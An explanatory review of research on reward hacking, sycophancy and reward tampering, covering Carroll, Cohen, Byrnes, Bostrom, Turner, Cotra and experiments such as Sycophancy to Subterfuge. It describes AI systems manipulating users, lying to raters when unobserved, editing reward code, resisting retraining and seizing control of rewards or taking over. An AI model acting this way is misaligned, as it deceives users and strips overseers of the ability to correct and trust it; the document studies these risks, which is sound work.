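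Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's judgements should count. The table applies each of them to ten steps with Bob, starting from his original views:

| What counts | Best policy for Bob | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| His judgement at each moment | Influence him | It pays to make people easier to please |
| His judgement at the end | Influence him | Everything he wanted earlier is ignored |
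| His judgement at the start | Leave him alone | He can't change his mind |
| The judgements he would have had without the agent | Leave him alone | The agent can't help him develop better ones |
| His judgement at each moment, if the agent doesn't affect how it develops | Leave him alone | Often little but inaction is allowed |
| Only the next reward | Leave him alone | Delayed harm and delayed benefits are ignored |
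| One version of Bob that the designer considers right | Depends on the version | The designer has to choose |
| Every possible version must like the result at least as much as inaction | Leave him alone | The versions may agree only on inaction |

An agent that adds up a live trainer's rewards follows the first rule. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

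The third rule can still do harm, though it may look safest because the agent gains nothing by changing the judgement it has to satisfy. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when training starts, the system will keep him a believer. The rule can also make people miserable. In another of the paper's examples, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it.

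Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Banning influence altogether would also rule out good teachers and therapists. Nor can we tell from the numbers alone which influence is good. The same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and many parents would then want the agent to go ahead. The researchers still hope for acceptable compromises, since people manage to help each other without having solved this problem.

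### How well countermeasures work

An owner could press red whenever her robot agrees with her too readily, but she would have to notice this while the robot is pleasing her. Most remedies researchers have tested therefore change the reward or the training data.

Sharma and colleagues tried one of the simplest remedies. Before the reward model scored an answer, they showed it an added exchange in which the user asks for the truth and the assistant agrees. The reward model then selected less sycophantic answers than it did without the exchange. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer it picked from 4,096 without the exchange was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. With the exchange, the rate was somewhat lower than 75%.

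Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example with the 55% preference, a penalty of 0.2 would exactly cancel that preference and keep the model at its original 20%. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents the increase with the smallest possible change to the trained model, but they didn't test the method. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

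Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't remove the problem, because people still write the criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. They trained a small model on scores from an AI judge, whose criteria either emphasised or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the criteria that emphasised them. They recommended more representative raters and a better balance of cases in the training data, but did not measure how much either would help.

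Giving user reactions less weight has a clearer effect. In Han and colleagues' experiment, reducing the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the loss of helpfulness from 16% to 4% and ended the repeated goodbyes, but it also eliminated about two thirds of the increase in hearts.

Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards against manipulation. In one, another language model filtered out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy setting, the trained model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through. In the booking setting, it stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

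The other safeguard was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. The model scored better on standard safety tests but still encouraged users' harmful urges in the therapy setting.

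## Taking control of the reward itself

Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with the process that produces or delivers it, without doing the task. A robot that flatters its owner still needs her to press the green button, but if it can pick up the remote itself, it no longer needs her approval. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask whether sufficiently capable agents will always find such shortcuts, which would limit how far developers can scale reinforcement learning.

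People often use "reward hacking" to mean both tampering and exploiting a flawed score, which makes experiments easy to misread. An agent that writes a bad program to pass weak tests has exploited a flawed score, because the tests ran as written, whereas an agent that alters the recorded result has tampered.

### What past rewards cannot show

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward. Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward.

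The agent's past data can't show whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera records, because the two have always been equal. But if the agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, it will receive the number on the paper as its reward.

The household robot faces the same ambiguity. A thousand presses of the green button for clean dishes are equally consistent with "reward comes when the owner is pleased" and "reward comes when the button goes down". If the robot accidentally rolls over the remote and presses the button, it learns that the second is correct. Its owner would prefer it to believe the first, because the more accurate belief makes the robot more dangerous.

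The magic box measures exactly what people want, so the problem would remain even if designers could define a perfect goal. Any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process that the agent may be able to interfere with.

### Six assumptions and where they might fail

The argument needs six assumptions. The first is that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, for example, must work out early in each game what scores points. But an agent with one narrow job can do it well without such hypotheses, and many systems receive no more rewards once training ends. Cohen accepts that narrow agents may be exceptions, but he expects agents that do varied work in the real world to keep learning what they should be doing. A robot that keeps getting new chores and rewards fits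 this assumption much better than one that only vacuums.

The next assumption is that the agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, and tests its hypotheses if the information is worth the price. Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps left and earns an average of 0.6 per step by doing chores. If only the button matters, it could earn 1 per step by pressing the button itself. It gives this a probability of 10%, and a test would cost it 5 in punishments. The expected gain is

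0.1 × (1 − 0.6) × 1,000 = 40

so it should run the test. With ten steps left the gain is only 0.4, and it shouldn't.

Designers don't have to build an agent that reasons this way. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent, which considers many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward. If it considers enough models, at least one will predict a bad result for any radically new plan, so the agent avoids such plans. The design is highly idealised, and at the time of the interview Cohen was struggling to make a practical version work.

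The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't start out considering the intended explanation far more plausible than the alternative. A chess program probably would, because "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory that includes the Earth, a computer and the people who run it. But a household robot already has to understand people and remote controls, so the button theory adds little complexity.

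One of the interviewers suggested that a trainer could rule out the wrong explanation by covering the box with paper during training and telling the agent that rewards given while it is covered don't count. But the agent could then learn that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone signals that it doesn't count. Cohen thinks that enough complications of this kind might make an agent ignore the wrong explanation, and he would like researchers to look into it. This may be where designers can do the most, since they choose how the agent learns and what it sees.

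The fourth assumption is that the agent gives up little reward by testing. This holds in the example above, but an owner who catches the robot with the remote might switch it off for good. If the chance of this is 10%, the test loses another 60 in expected rewards from chores, which is more than the 40 it could gain. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to usually find a test that loses less reward. He agrees that the assumption fails for an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards, because the test takes up too much of that period.

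An agent that knows how its reward works still needs a way to secure it, and the fifth assumption is that one exists. The robot can expect to earn 600 from its remaining 1,000 steps of chores. Taking the remote earns it 1,000 if it can keep the remote and nothing if its owner immediately switches the robot off. Taking the remote therefore gives a higher expected reward only if the robot's chance of keeping it is above 60%. A robot too weak to have that chance does the dishes, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it were stronger.

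Cohen argues that an agent whose goal extends over the next million years would gain from reducing its risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, so it would have a use for any energy or material it could get. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the paper's conclusion as a competition for resources that leaves people no energy to grow food.

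But a designer could leave the agent no way to take control of its reward. Cohen suggests sealing the agent in a room with a human operator, letting it communicate only by text, and having it maximize only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It might still manipulate the operator, but it would have no incentive to plan anything for the world outside. This design has two limitations: the operator could only bring out ideas she understood, and it wouldn't work for a robot that has to act outside the room, such as one that clears the table.

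The last assumption is that an advanced agent beats weaker opponents whenever winning is possible. People would start with large advantages, though, such as control of the power supply, just as a strong chess player can lose to a beginner after giving up enough pieces. People could also use other AI systems as guards. Cohen replies that guards that maximise their own reward would stand aside if the agent offered them the maximum reward forever. This is a serious problem for such guards, but not for systems that pursue no long-term reward.

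Cohen thinks the outcome is likely in practice, although he says agents this advanced could be 80 years away. If each of the six assumptions independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six hold would be 26%. But a more capable agent makes several of them more likely at once, so the actual probability could be considerably higher.

### What a reward button can buy

Byrnes describes a simpler route to the same danger in *Reward button alignment* (2025). He assumes an agent that learns in roughly the way he thinks the human brain does. The agent has a model of the world and a value function, a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is. It uses this estimate to choose plans, and the rewards it receives afterwards correct the estimate.

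Suppose the programmers connect this agent's reward to a button on the wall. They first let the agent learn about the world from sources such as videos, and they remove competing rewards, such as one for curiosity. Then they press the button a few times while the agent watches. The agent sees someone press the button just before every reward, so its value function assigns a high value to that sight, and the agent starts to make plans that lead to it. Telling the agent about the button would not have this effect. Byrnes compares the button presses to giving a person a few doses of an addictive drug.

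The agent doesn't need millions of rewards before it can take control of the reward. After one delicious meal, a person can find their way back to the restaurant, even if they have to book a table and work out a new bus route. The meal gives them a reason to return, and they use what they know about the world to figure out how.

People could then get the agent to do work by promising to press the button. In Byrnes's example, the owner gives the agent an account containing $100,000 and promises to press the button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After the withdrawal, she waits a year before pressing the button while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or suspicious. She doesn't need to understand how the agent made the money, but she needs a record of keeping her promises.

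The delay means the agent has to care about the distant future. If it discounts rewards by 1% a day, a reward a year away is worth only about 2.6% of an immediate one. An agent patient enough to work for a reward that far away is also patient enough to plan how to take over the button.

The arrangement fails once the agent can manipulate the person who holds the button, or seize the button. Byrnes is unsure what the agent would do next. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons. It would also have a reason to get rid of anyone who might interfere. Byrnes calls the plan terrible but expects people to be tempted by it, because it would work well at first.

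He also considers using the agent only until it has designed a safer successor. The agent might produce a plan that convinces people but doesn't work, because even human experts disagree about which plans are sound. A debate between two copies of the agent might expose such a plan, but both would benefit from gaining control of the buttons, so they might cooperate against the judge.

A commenter on the essay doubts that the agent would keep wanting the button pressed, since addicts often want to quit or look for a better drug. Byrnes replies that addicts have other desires that compete with the drug, which is why he would first remove such desires from the agent. This answers only part of the objection, because he admits he can't predict how the agent's values would extend to situations it has never encountered, such as a chance to take control.

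### Reward tokens

Nick Bostrom proposed a more secure version of the button in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *Reward button alignment* quotes. The designers generate secret sequences of numbers before they create the AI, and build it to value receiving them. They hand out these reward tokens while the AI cooperates, and destroy the rest if it tries to seize them. The AI can't produce a token by interfering with its own reward signal.

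The first token gives the AI 99% of all the value it could ever get, and each later token gives 99% of what is left. The tokens are thus worth 0.99, 0.0099, 0.000099 and so on, as if the AI had a discount factor of 0.01, so it has almost no reason to risk the next token for the sake of later ones.

In Bostrom's example, the AI believes that cooperation carries a risk of less than 1% of losing the next token and rebellion a risk of at least 2%. Count the value of all the remaining tokens as 1. If the AI always cooperates, it gets each token with a probability of at least 0.99, for an expected value of at least 0.99. If it rebels, it gets the next token with a probability of at most 0.98. Even if it were then certain to get all the later ones, the total would be at most

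0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802

so it cooperates.

The margin is small, and Bostrom lists several ways it could disappear. The operators might change their minds, raise their standards, fall ill or fail to notice that the AI has done its part. Human raters make mistakes far more often than 1% of the time. If the people who hand out the tokens wrongly withhold 16% of them, the error rate implied by the agreement between InstructGPT's contractors, cooperation is worth only 0.84. The AI would then do better to rebel, even if rebelling carried a 10% risk of losing the next token. The scheme also assumes that people can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest.

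Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to simply give an AI a final goal, as the proposal requires. Designers could instead train it to want the tokens, much as they would train it to want the button. He considers this only slightly better than a button on the wall, because the AI could still threaten or deceive the people who hold the tokens.

### Does reward become the goal?

All these scenarios involve an agent that pursues its reward, or the event that delivers it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes that training usually produces such agents. By his definition, an agent optimises reward only if it would reliably choose getting a reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting a reward. He expects most agents to end up caring about something else, such as clean rooms.

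In his example, a person presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The agent later discovers that if it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again and less likely to put rubbish away. An agent that cares about putting rubbish away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

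The COACH algorithm shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Its update makes the action just taken more or less likely, and nothing in it gives the agent a desire for reward. A robot that has never touched the remote doesn't learn to touch it. But if the robot accidentally presses the green button on 0.1% of the occasions when it could, eight rewarded presses raise that probability to 56%, using the step size from the earlier example. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it understands what pressing it would do.

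He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking that object and seeking anything red.

Cohen replies that evolution is slow and crude and hasn't had time to adapt people to contraception or sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm can test an agent on imagined situations like these before they occur. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. In an unfamiliar game, the agent has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. It could then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls this "wanting reward".

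Turner later limited his essay to agents that directly adjust their policy without planning with a model of the world. He also concedes that some agents may care about reward to a lesser degree. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The post includes a request for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms these are.

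Turner and Byrnes both expect the agent to value whatever the learning algorithm connects with the reward, so they disagree less than it appears. In Turner's example, the agent is dealing with rubbish when the reward arrives, while in Byrnes's it is watching someone press a button. Byrnes thinks that if the button were hidden, so that the reward seemed to come from the work itself, the agent would still try to gain power, but with a different motive. The agent's values therefore depend on what it notices and understands when it is rewarded. A language model is trained on text about rewards before it receives any, so rewarding it could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

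### One goal for many tasks

Some of Turner's critics reply that training favours compact goals. A robot that does 1,000 chores could have a separate habit for each, but a single goal and a general ability to plan would take up less of its network. If a single goal drives its cleaning, cooking and childcare, "make the owner press green" is a strong candidate, because all the chores have the green press in common.

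This argument is stronger for a general agent than for one that only picks up rubbish, but it has gaps. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks favour compact solutions in this sense. Other compact goals, such as "do what the owner asks", would fit nearly as well. A network could also store a compact rule for choosing a different goal in each situation.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) makes the most direct argument about human raters. She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train one model, Alex, on a very wide range of computer tasks. To score well on all of them, Alex learns a lot about the world, including how its training works and what its raters believe.

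Cotra argues that raters' mistakes favour an agent that aims for high ratings over one that is honest. Suppose raters reject five out of 100 honest answers because they are mistaken about the facts. An honest agent gets 95 approvals, but an agent that predicts what raters want to hear can get all 100. Punishing the lies that people catch reduces lying, but it also rewards an agent for lying only when it won't be caught. In her scenario, the agent, Alex, behaves well as long as people control its rewards. Once Alex does much of the company's work and people can no longer follow what it does, it could get more reward by taking control of the rewards itself.

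She argues that the danger doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward for its own sake. An agent with some other long-term goal would also have reason to behave well during training, so that people don't change it, and to take control later. This makes her argument more robust to Turner's objection, though the argument still requires Alex to have some long-term goal.

Her conclusion assumes that the company is racing to deploy its model, makes only basic safety efforts, and can reach very advanced abilities with this kind of training. Experiments showing that human raters approve of persuasive errors are good evidence for one of her premises. It is much less certain that a model would respond by pursuing ratings in general rather than by picking up a collection of separate bad habits.

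### Steering rewards by user satisfaction

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward. For someone learning Spanish, it might use exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and the system would use those reports to adjust how the measurements are combined, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a great deal of learning.

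This would greatly reduce the human time training takes. But Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the agent could tamper with all of these measurements. It could attach a step counter to a paint shaker, bribe the Spanish examiner, or force the user to exercise. If user satisfaction also counts, it could force or manipulate users into reporting satisfaction.

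Silver suggested in a podcast that a system that detects human distress would change course before it did serious damage, though he doesn't claim to have the full answer. Byrnes replied that choosing among many reward formulas doesn't help if a powerful agent would do something terrible under each of them. Developers can currently correct a badly behaved agent by switching it off and changing its reward. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

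Byrnes's objection is strong against the claim that user feedback makes a powerful agent safe, but weaker as a prediction of what such agents would do, because an agent may not learn to pursue exactly what its reward measures. Byrnes himself gives the example that people often avoid an addictive drug because they know they would enjoy it. However, he sees no reason to expect such deviations to make an agent kinder, and Silver and Sutton don't give one. He is less worried about the kindness of today's language models, because they learned much of their behaviour from human text.

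### Removing the reason to tamper

Another approach is to design the agent so that it gains nothing by tampering. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe one way to do this, current-RF (reward function) optimisation, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent judges every plan by the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function.

Suppose the household robot's reward model gives +1 for every cup in the sink. The robot could deliver three cups, or it could rewrite the model to give +100 for doing nothing. An agent that chooses the option with the highest predicted future reward would rewrite the model. If the robot instead scores both options with its current reward model, the rewrite is worth 0 and the three cups are worth 3, so it delivers the cups.

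This only works if the agent can look up how its present reward function would score a plan. It can't do that when an owner gives the reward by remote, but it could with a reward model trained on her judgements. The robot could still fool the model by holding a photograph of a full sink in front of the camera. It might also resist retraining, because a corrected reward model could lead it to deliver fewer cups.

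An agent that is still learning what its owner wants can also cheat by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* mentions a program that asks a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user enters the right one, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password. The paper explains that this kind of manipulation is impossible if the agent's actions can't influence the learning process. A live trainer is very far from meeting that condition, since even a cup of tea may change the rewards she gives.

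### What experiments have found

In the best-known tampering experiments, programs gave the rewards instead of people. In an early one, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of exercises with flawed scoring. In the first, the model could score well by flattering a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave the model access to code that appeared to calculate its reward. It had never practised changing such code, but it did so in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. Retraining the model to behave well in the early exercises made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

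The model left the code alone in more than 99% of trials, which fits Turner's view that training doesn't usually produce agents that seek reward above all. Yet it did sometimes tamper, although nobody had trained it on that step. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that the altered files played no part in the actual training, so the model could not learn that tampering increases reward. If it could have, even rare tampering could quickly have become common, as in the example of the robot that pressed its own button by accident.

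Later studies have tested whether a model that learns to exploit one score also starts to behave badly elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that used real programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on these tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary criminals. CyberScoop reports that the dishonesty spread well beyond programming. The rewards came from automatic tests rather than human raters.

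Surprisingly, strictly forbidding the model to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely, while telling it that cheating was acceptable in this exercise largely prevented cheating from leading to other misbehavior. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against orders also learns to disobey. The experiment is good evidence that one rewarded fault can cause others, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the hints. It also doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake.

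OpenAI found a much smaller effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Researchers compared models that had learned to exploit programming tasks with similar models that hadn't. All of them scored 0% on the main test for harmful behaviour, so they looked for subtler signs, such as deception. In versions of GPT-4o trained to exploit rewards, an internal feature associated with a toxic persona was more active than in ordinary versions but less active than in models trained on bad advice. The two companies used different models and training, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the damage depends heavily on those details.

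A model can learn to cheat without receiving any rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study that trained models on examples of harmless cheating. The models then found new ways to cheat on other tasks, and some also misbehaved more broadly. Because imitation alone was enough to cause this, it is harder to tell whether models in the other experiments were pursuing reward or just behaving like the kind of character that cheats.

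Training on human comparisons can also strengthen a model's biases, because the answers people compare usually come from the model itself. Suppose a model mentions a particular brand only in its best answers. Raters choose those answers for their quality, and the reward model learns to reward the brand name as well. *Alignment Tampering* studies how RLHF can reinforce unwanted behaviour such as brand promotion or political propaganda. It distinguishes this from reward tampering because the result is a stronger bias rather than a higher reward. This can happen without anyone corrupting the data and without the model being aware that it is being trained.
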